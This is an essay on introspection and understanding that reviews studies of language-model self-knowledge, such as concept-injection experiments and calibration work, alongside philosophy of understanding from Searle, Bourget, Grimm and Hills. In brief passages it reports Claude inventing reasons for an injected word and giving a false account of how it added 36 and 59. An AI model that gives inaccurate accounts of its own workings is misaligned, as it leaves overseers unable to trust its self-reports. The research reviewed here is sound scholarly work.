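Song, Hu and Mahowald tested whether models have privileged access to their own grammar in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). A model can favour one of two sentences by giving it a higher probability, or by choosing it when asked which is better. If a model had privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. They did to some extent, but similarity between models largely explained the difference. A model's answers also matched the probabilities of other models that behaved like it, so a closer match with its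 own probabilities would be expected even without privileged access, because a model is most similar to itself.

This objection doesn't show that Binder and colleagues' results are wrong. Someone who predicts her own choices by imagining herself in a situation may predict her twin's equally well, but she is still using her own mind. The objection does suggest that the models have a good working copy of themselves rather than a way of looking inside. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) is consistent with this interpretation. It uses tasks on which different models give very different answers, so that a model can't succeed by guessing what models in general would say. It reports that the leading models show some ability to introspect on what they would do, but that even large models have very little insight into the mechanisms behind their behavior.

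Some researchers do not require privileged access for introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) discuss a model that describes the process behind its own creative writing and another that correctly infers its own *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. They do not consider the description introspection, but they count the inference as a minimal example of it, presumably without any conscious experience.

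In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), a reply, Song, Lederman and their co-authors argue that this account of introspection is too weak. They think an introspective method must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model that infers its temperature from how strange its own writing looks doesn't meet this standard, because anybody who reads the writing can make the same inference.

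Part of this disagreement is about the word "introspection". The temperature affects the model's writing, which affects its report, so the report can be grounded even though the model has no advantage over a reader. Likewise, if the speaker's rule for "seem" shaped her talk, and she found the rule through her recordings, then the rule helped to cause her report. So knowing one's own rule doesn't require privileged access, although reporting a state that doesn't show in behaviour would.

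### Altering a model's activations

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, uses a stricter definition of introspection. He requires a model's report on an internal state to meet four conditions.

- **Accuracy.** The report is true.
- **Grounding.** The report would have been different if the state had been different.
- **Internality.** The model doesn't learn about the state by reading its own earlier output.
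- **Metacognitive representation.** The model represents the fact that it is in the state before or while it reports it, and doesn't just turn the state into words.

The last condition excludes true reports that a model can make without registering anything about itself. For example, if someone stimulates a model so that it is inclined to say "love", and asks what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because that is now the most likely word. This report is true, and the stimulation caused it.

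Lindsey tested whether language models can detect a concept injected into their activations. He recorded a model's activations when it was about to discuss, for example, bread, and subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern that represented bread. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The model could not answer this question just by saying "bread". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models he tested, reported the injection and named the right concept on about 20 per cent of trials when he chose the best layer and strength. They did so before the word had appeared in their output, so they could not have inferred the injection from their own text. The released Claude models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, and injections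 did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions.

In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually apologised and called the word an accident. But if he had injected the pattern for bread at an earlier point, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread. Its judgment about its intention depended partly on an earlier inner state, as a grounded report should, but the invented reason did not.

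A language model seems able to detect that a concept has been injected without being able to name it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Qwen3-235B detected the injection 53.9 per cent of the time at the best layer for detection, but it named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time at any layer. Nearly three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept, but they weren't.

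Right answers also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to reply, it detected injections about as often as before, but at many layers it mentioned the right concept much less. They conclude that the model detects that something is unusual, and that the continuing injection then pushes it towards the right word. This is a little like the feeling of knowing, in which a person senses that something is in her memory but not what it is.

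One reason for caution is that injections can also make a model agree to odd suggestions. At one setting, Qwen said in 29 per cent of its coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. The effect Lederman and Mahowald describe holds only for the layers where the model answered yes clearly more often when asked about itself than when asked about another model.

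#### A circuit that holds back "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma3-27B detects injections. By default, certain features in the model's later layers, which the researchers call gates, promote the answer "no". An injected pattern activates many weaker features in earlier layers, and these suppress the gates. When the researchers returned the gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 per cent to 10.1 per cent. The model's ability to name the concept fell much less, which supports the view that naming depends largely on other parts of the model.

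A model that had only learned to predict text claimed to notice an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In another family of models, where the researchers could examine each stage of training, the ability to tell whether there was an injection appeared when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Ordinary training on good answers was not enough. None of the answers used in training had to be about injections.

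Later training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the part of Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, it detected 63.8 per cent of injections instead of 10.8, but it also gave false alarms on 7.3 per cent of the other trials. Training seems to have made the model less likely to report what it detects about itself. Ian Phillips made a similar suggestion about patients with blindsight. The suggestion is easier to test in models, because researchers can remove what suppresses the reports.

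#### Something unusual, or something unusual in me?

A model could do well in these experiments by answering "yes" whenever its activations are unusual, even if it represented nothing about its own states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) therefore added trials in which nothing was injected but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had distinguished injections from ordinary trials, but they often called these new trials injections too. With "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, Llama did little better than chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

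These models seem to have detected that something was odd, but not whether it came from the text or from an injection. People can also be aware of a thought and wrong about where it came from. A woman who hums a tune all morning knows that it is in her head but may not realise that she heard it on the radio. Singh and colleagues accept this. They distinguish representing a state from knowing its source, and they don't claim that the models can't introspect.

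They ask for evidence that a model represents its own state, and they don't think accuracy can provide it. An engineer could write a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too high. The program might never make a mistake, but it would be no more introspective than a car's low-fuel light. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a looser standard. It treats detecting something unusual as a possible first stage of introspection, and excludes only a direct link from the disturbance to the answer. On that view, what happens between the disturbance and the answer matters most, and finding out requires looking inside the model.

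Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested how hard it is to find the disturbance. They showed a model nine short sentences, altered its activations while it processed one of them, and asked it which one it was. They also trained a simple classifier to answer the same question from the model's activations just before it replied. Random guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time.

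Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the classifier was right 98.3 per cent of the time and the model itself 11.1 per cent. By the end of basic training, the classifier scored 99.1 per cent and the model 89.6 per cent. In Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's terms, the information was in the system long before it was available to the system. The classifier scored 37.2 per cent even before training, when the weights were random, so an alteration leaves a trace that is easy to read even in a network that has learned nothing.

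A high score on this test is less impressive because the answer is so easy to detect. A model that can find an altered sentence may still have no access to how it adds two numbers. Rubin and colleagues add that the model may not use the same trace as the classifier, and that its score depended heavily on where they made the change. The score fell from 89.6 per cent to 37.7 per cent when they altered a slightly later layer.

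Their result seems to conflict with the finding that a model needs later training to detect injections, since OLMo could locate an altered sentence without that training. But OLMo was asked which sentence was altered, so it did not have to decide whether any had been. A model that can compare nine sentences may still be unable to judge how large a disturbance has to be before "yes" is the right answer.

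#### Why this leaves experience open

None of these experiments settles whether a model has experiences. Lindsey explicitly leaves that question aside, and warns that when Claude describes an injected thought as intense or intrusive, it may have made up the description. Claude could have drawn on the many accounts of intrusive thoughts in its training data.

His fourth condition resembles Rosenthal's higher-order thought, so if a model met it, a follower of Rosenthal might conclude that the state it reported was conscious. But that would follow only if the state was a mental state and the model's representation of it counted as a thought that the model itself was in that state. We can learn from the experiments which states cause a model's reports, but Rosenthal and Block could agree about that and still disagree about experience.

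### Predicting success and failure

People can be wrong about their own abilities, like the woman who didn't know she could swim. For a language model, the simplest case is predicting whether it will answer a question correctly.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that large models could estimate fairly well whether their answers were right. When the questions were in a suitable format, the models were well *calibrated*, meaning that the probabilities they gave to their answers were close to the rate at which those answers were right. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they knew the answer.

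A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence estimates don't distinguish at all between the questions it can answer and the ones it can't. For example, a model that gets 60 per cent of the questions right, and gives 60 per cent as its estimate every time, is perfectly calibrated. Conversely, a model might be far too confident overall and still give higher estimates to the questions it gets right.

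*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports that all the models tested overestimated their chances of completing tasks, but most could distinguish the tasks they would complete from those they would not better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at making this distinction. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along.

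A model's answer when asked how confident it is may reflect how people usually talk about confidence, as may a person's answer when asked whether she is guessing. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) used a method from animal research, letting models answer a question themselves or pass it to a teammate, much as Hampton's monkeys could take a test or decline it. Leading models released since early 2024 showed a limited ability to use their own confidence in making this choice, and that ability depended on the context.

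As with the monkeys, a model may rely on cues that an onlooker could also use. For example, most people would expect a question about an obscure medieval bishop to be harder than one about the capital of France, whoever answers it. Researchers can control for this by comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. According to Binder and colleagues, Kadavath's group tried this with models of the GPT-3 generation, and the results were mixed but mostly favoured self-prediction.

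The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude adds also studied how it decides whether it knows about a person. Lindsey, one of the researchers, reports that the mechanism for recognising a name seemed to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about the person. A model can therefore recognise a name and answer a question about the person even though it has no answer stored. Familiar numbers misled the people in Reder and Ritter's experiment in much the same way.

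A signal of this kind can be useful, and it can be based on a real internal state of the model, its familiarity with the name. But if the model then says that it knows the answer, familiarity with the name has caused a report about knowledge of the answer. Researchers could test whether such reports ever depend on the answer itself by removing a stored fact, leaving the name as familiar as before, and checking whether the model still says it knows the answer.

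## Whether understanding requires awareness

Even if a model's report that it knows an answer did depend on the stored answer, someone could still deny that the model understands what it says. A common reason is that the model "isn't aware of anything". This can mean that understanding requires conscious experience, which the model may lack, or that nobody understands something without being aware that she understands it. A person or machine can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. A woman absorbed in a proof may experience vividly how its steps fit together without thinking about herself, and a machine with no experience might keep an accurate record of which proofs it can explain.

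### The man in the room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The programs could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so, because they had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tested this claim by imagining himself doing the program's job.

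He is alone in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and sending other symbols back. He doesn't know that the batches are information about restaurants, a story and some questions, or that he is sending back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. His argument can be set out like this:

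1. Running a program is just handling symbols according to their shapes.
2. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
3. The man in the room runs it and doesn't understand Chinese.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

According to the *systems reply*, the second step is false. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system wouldn't either, because it would be just a part of him.

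This doesn't follow, because something can be true of part of a person without being true of the person. In Julesz's experiment with dots, something in the viewers registered the mismatch between the images in their two eyes, but the viewers did not. Searle also says that the part of the man that handles Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another. But that is how things look to the man, and a defender of the systems reply denies that his view settles the question.

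The man lacks an understanding of Chinese, not just awareness that he understands it. Suppose a note in Chinese says that the building is on fire and asks what to do. The man sends back advice to leave at once but doesn't leave himself, because the information about the fire isn't available to him for any reasoning or action of his own. His case therefore differs from that of Radford's Jean, who seemed to know a date while insisting that he was guessing.

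The man's ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence about the whole system. He only has to match shapes, so he would be just as ignorant whether or not the system understood Chinese. To conclude that there is no understanding anywhere in the system, Searle needs another premise, such as that any understanding in it would have to be the man's.

The argument also doesn't show that understanding requires experience. In 1980 Searle concluded that a program alone can't make symbols be about anything. He thought brains do this through their physical and chemical powers, and that other materials might have the same powers. He tied aboutness to consciousness only later, with his connection principle.

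### Experiencing an idea

Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, argues directly that understanding requires experience. He distinguishes believing something from grasping it. His example is Jane, who has smoked for over fifteen years and knows all about the dangers. When a colleague who smokes gets lung cancer, Jane learns nothing new about the risk, but she grasps it for the first time and gives up smoking. Similarly, many people know that the Sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth, but grasp this better when they picture a basketball next to an apple seed.

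Bourget holds that to grasp a proposition at a given moment is to have an experience with that proposition as its content. A sleeping person can still grasp it in the sense of being disposed to have such an experience when it matters.

The main rival view is that grasping a proposition consists in being able to reason with it. Bourget objects that it is hard to say how much reasoning this takes. Every proposition has infinitely many consequences, but a brain can draw only finitely many. If grasp were the proportion of consequences a person can draw, nobody would grasp anything.

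He also argues that the ability to reason isn't enough for understanding. He knows that the Sun's volume is about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres, and can infer that it is larger than his house and that he couldn't eat it. Yet his thoughts would have been the same if the numeral had stood for ten times as much. Someone who has never seen colours could learn enough about red to draw more conclusions about it than most people can, without grasping what red is.

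The example of colour is convincing, but this person mainly lacks an idea of what it is like to see red, which unsurprisingly requires experience. The example of the Sun is less convincing. An astronomer who can't picture the Sun's volume, but can work out how long its fuel will last, surely understands the Sun better than a child who has only pictured the basketball. Jane may have stopped smoking because her colleague's illness frightened or saddened her. Bourget accepts that emotions can change behaviour in this way, but says that Jane's case is supposed to be different. He can stipulate this because he invented the case, but an invented case isn't evidence that real people stop smoking because they grasp something.

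Even if Bourget is right that grasping is a matter of experience, people don't have to be aware that they understand. To grasp that smoking is dangerous, Jane has to experience the thought that it is dangerous, which is different from having a feeling of understanding. Bourget suggests that most experiences of this kind go unnoticed, because noticing them would require further connections to memory and speech. McSweeney, in *Why Mary Left Her Room*, agrees that grasping is a matter of experience but adds a higher-order mental act, which matches what a person experiences with what she is thinking about.

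### Understanding that one understands

Zagzebski (2001), in *Recovering Understanding*, describes understanding as comprehending a structure, such as a car, a piece of music or a network of causes. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, quotes her claim that "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands". This resembles the KK principle, but Zagzebski allows that people may know something without knowing that they know it. She thinks understanding is different because it consists in seeing how things fit together, and people are aware of what they see in this way.

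Grimm replies with an example. Your refrigerator is warm and its light is off, and you notice that it is unplugged. You think you understand why it stopped working. In fact it had a short circuit, and somebody unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. You felt that you understood, but you were wrong about the cause, so you didn't. One could say that you still understood something more general, that refrigerators need electricity. But that is also a claim about the world, and you can't find out whether it is true by looking inward.

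Jonathan Kvanvig accepts that understanding requires truth, but thinks the rest depends on what happens in the mind. He imagines someone who picks up an accurate book about why the Comanches dominated the southern plains, when most of the other books within reach are full of mistakes. Kvanvig says that she doesn't know why the Comanches dominated, because she found the accurate book by luck, but that she does understand why. In his view, she understands because her beliefs are true, she sees how they fit together, and nothing seems wrong from her own point of view.

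Grimm thinks that luck can prevent understanding too. In another of his examples, a blacksmith likes to heat his anvil so that a chestnut lying on it bursts at the moment his hammer touches it. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the hammer itself breaks the chestnut. Becky, a passerby, concludes that the hammer broke it. She is right, but Grimm denies that she understands why it broke, because on almost any other day she would have been wrong. If Grimm is right, whether Becky understands depends partly on the blacksmith's habits, which she can't discover by reflecting.

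These examples show that it can seem to people that they understand something when they don't. But Zagzebski's claim, taken literally, is that anyone who understands something is aware of understanding it. A counterexample would have to be someone who understands something without being aware that she does.

Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, suggests that young children and animals can understand something without being aware that they understand it. He holds that understanding why a cup of coffee spilled means grasping what the spill depended on. Someone who understands this can pick out the knee that nudged the table, rather than the music or the time of day, and can tell that the coffee would not have spilled without the nudge. An 11-month-old who pushes a stand and sees a toy fall off it will probably push the stand again the next time she wants a toy from it. She seems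 to grasp what the fall depended on, but she can't explain it and may be unable to reflect on it.

Grimm also describes experiments by Susan Carey and her colleagues, in which a beanbag flew out from behind a screen. When the screen was removed, infants of 7 to 10 months looked longer if nobody was there who could have thrown it. This is weak evidence of understanding, because surprise only requires having expected something else. Better evidence comes from Alison Gopnik's experiments, in which two- and three-year-olds worked out whether the shape, colour or size of a block made a machine play music, partly by trying blocks themselves.

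One could defend Zagzebski's claim by limiting it to reflective understanding, much as Sosa distinguishes reflective from animal knowledge. Grimm doesn't object to the distinction. But if people need to be aware of their understanding only when it is reflective, the requirement comes from reflection, not from understanding itself.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge their own understanding of everyday things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method.

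1. People learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these work.
4. They answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation of it.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

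People rated their understanding of mechanisms higher before they tried to explain them than afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Mills and Keil (2004) also found it in second and fourth graders asked about mechanical devices.

The lower ratings are unlikely to be due only to a hard writing task making people modest, because people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

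People may also have misunderstood what they were rating. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. If people thought the first rating was about how to use a zip, they may have been right to rate themselves highly. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also rate themselves highly because they count what they could easily look up or ask an AI as something they already know.

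Whatever the cause, these results are a problem for Zagzebski's further claim that someone troubled by sceptical doubts can trust an apparent state of understanding more than almost any other state. They don't refute the claim that anyone who understands is aware of it, because the people in the experiments didn't understand. But they suggest that people can't tell whether they understand something from the feeling of understanding alone. The people in the experiments found out by thinking about the zip and seeing how much of it they could explain.

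### Understanding as a set of abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills makes such abilities part of what understanding is. In *Understanding Why* (2016), she says roughly that if q is the reason why p, someone who understands why p can do the following in suitable circumstances:

- follow another person's explanation of why p;
- explain why p in her own words;
- conclude that p from the information that q;
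- conclude something similar to p from information similar to q;
- give q as the explanation when told that p;
- give the right explanation when told something similar to p.

A child may learn from her father that the refrigerator stopped because someone unplugged it. She may be able to repeat this, and Hills would allow that she knows why it stopped. But if she can't say what will happen to a lamp when someone unplugs it, she doesn't yet understand why the refrigerator stopped.

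This list partly avoids Bourget's objection about infinitely many consequences, since a person has to handle only similar cases, though it isn't clear how similar they must be. A person can explain why p in her own words only if the reason is available to her for reasoning and report, so Hills's account requires something like access consciousness. It doesn't require her to think about herself, since a mechanic can explain why a refrigerator stopped while thinking only about the refrigerator.

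Dennett first separates ability from understanding, then gradually reconnects them. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he argues that evolution and computers both produce *competence without comprehension*. Human lift operators once followed instructions about when to stop and how to level the floor. Engineers later built lifts that did the same without an operator, and nobody thinks these lifts understand the instructions.

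But Dennett thinks comprehension is made up of further competences, such as noticing that an instruction makes no sense today, rather than being an extra ingredient that operators had and lifts lack. He also thinks it comes in degrees. If he is right, there need not be a point at which a system becomes aware of its competence and so begins to understand. Someone who agrees with Bourget will object that one could keep adding competences forever without adding any experience. Dennett would reply that nothing is left to add, and the disagreement is then about experience in general rather than understanding.

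### Structure inside a language model

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for understanding in how a model's parts work together. They assume that understanding something means grasping connections, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding.

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of one thing. Researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they amplified it greatly, the model said that it was the bridge.
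- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects things as the facts connect them, and can keep track of changes.
- **Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with a rule that covers them.

Their main example of tracking changes is Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned from written lists of moves in the board game Othello. It never saw a board or the rules. One move in Othello can turn over many discs, so the position is hard to work out from a list of moves. Kenneth Li and colleagues could still read the state of each square from the model's activations, with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent. When they edited the activations to represent a black disc as white, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

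The example also applies to Searle's Chinese room. Suppose the man in the room works through Othello-GPT's calculations with pencil and paper. He need not know that the numbers relate to a game, but they still represent the state of a board. Searle says that any information in a program exists only in the eyes of the people who interpret it. That is harder to maintain here, because changing the numbers for one disc changes the resulting moves in a predictable way. Searle could still say that representing a board is not the same as understanding Othello.

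To illustrate principled understanding, Beckmann and Queloz describe a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a circle of 113, the way one adds hours on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 past a full turn, so the answer is 13. The network soon got every sum in its training set right but did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, it began to get nearly all the new sums right too. It had found a general method that treats the numbers as angles. In Davies's terms, it had changed from something like List into something like Syst.

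Language models don't always use these mechanisms when they could. Near the end of a game, Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its representation of the board, perhaps because simpler tricks are good enough by then. Beckmann and Queloz therefore think it is better to ask which mechanism a model uses for a particular task than whether language models understand.

None of this requires a model to have experiences or to represent its own understanding. But Beckmann and Queloz assume that understanding consists in grasping connections, and they treat the right inner organisation as a counterpart of grasping. So their examples can't persuade someone who, like Bourget, thinks that grasping is an experience.

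### A calculator, an expert and a student

A calculator adds correctly, but Searle says that his adding machine understands nothing, and Hills and Dennett would presumably agree. It is less clear what Beckmann and Queloz should say, because a calculator also uses a general method instead of a list of sums. They might answer that the network discovered its method, whereas engineers built the calculator's method into it. But a new machine given a copy of the network's weights would work the same way without having discovered anything, and if that machine understands addition, it is hard to see why the calculator doesn't.

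The calculator lacks understanding because it can't explain a sum, follow an explanation or use the result to decide whether there is enough money for lunch. Self-awareness wouldn't fix this. A light that came on whenever it was adding would represent its own state without improving its understanding, and a flash of experience with each sum wouldn't obviously help either. Claude failed in a different way when it gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59. The school method it described explains why the sum is 95, though not how the model got there, and on Hills's account understanding the sum requires only an explanation of why it is 95.

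An expert chicken sexer can reliably tell male chicks from female ones but may be unable to say how. Similarly, a speaker who hears "the child seems sleeping" knows she is right to judge it a bad sentence but can't say why, a point Waights Hickman makes about such speakers in *Practical Knowledge and Linguistic Competence*. By Hills's standard, the speaker doesn't understand why the sentence is bad. But she does understand what the words mean, and understanding a word seems to require very little. Waights Hickman describes Anne, who learns a word from someone who means to mislead her but accidentally tells her the right meaning. Anne still understands the word, even if Grimm is right that such luck would stop her from understanding why a chestnut broke.

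Some experts can't put their reasons into words but, unlike the chicken sexer, can still show them. Bourget discusses someone who has learned from playing with an orrery, a mechanical model of the planets, why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. She can't explain it in words, but she can show it by turning the model. Bourget thinks this shows that she can grasp something without being able to reason about it much. But if she can also tell which way a planet will seem to go when she turns the model further, she has the ability that Grimm describes. The chicken sexer can't show anyone what would have to be different for a male chick to look female. So the important difference is that she can use the reason, even though neither of them can state it.

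A student of English might recite the rule that an "-ing" verb can't directly follow "seems", and then mark "the film seems interesting" as a mistake. He may be certain that he understands the rule, but he can't tell which sentences it covers. Hills would say that he doesn't understand it, because he can't draw the right conclusions from it.

The student is a harder case for Bourget because he seems to have a conscious thought of the rule. Bourget could answer that the student experiences only the words, not their meaning. We would then need a way to tell whether he experiences the meaning too, and the obvious way is to see whether he can apply the rule. Asking him wouldn't settle it, since Bourget allows that a person may not notice such experiences.

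### What has to be available

To understand a sentence, a speaker needs access to what it means, but not to the rules of her language. That access lets her leave when someone tells her the building is on fire. The man in Searle's Chinese room doesn't have it for Chinese sentences. A swimmer needs even less to understand how to swim, if that just means having the know-how.

Understanding why something happens does require access to the reason it happens. The toddler with the stand has a little of this access, because she can use what the fall depended on to get a toy next time. The mechanic has more, because he can also explain why a refrigerator stopped and apply the explanation to a lamp. Neither needs access to the brain processes that led to a correct conclusion, and neither has to think "I understand this".

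A few kinds of understanding require some form of awareness. Understanding what it is like to see red probably requires having had a similar experience. And to understand why *she* rejects "the child seems sleeping", the speaker needs more than a grammar book. She also has to represent the rule as hers and be right that it produced her judgment. This requires self-awareness because she is trying to understand herself.

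Knowing how far one's understanding goes can also be useful. Someone who mistakes knowing how to use a refrigerator for knowing how it works may take it apart and be unable to put it back together. Grimm suggests that wisdom, unlike understanding, requires people to reflect on what they know and put it into words, because we expect a wise person to be able to give advice.
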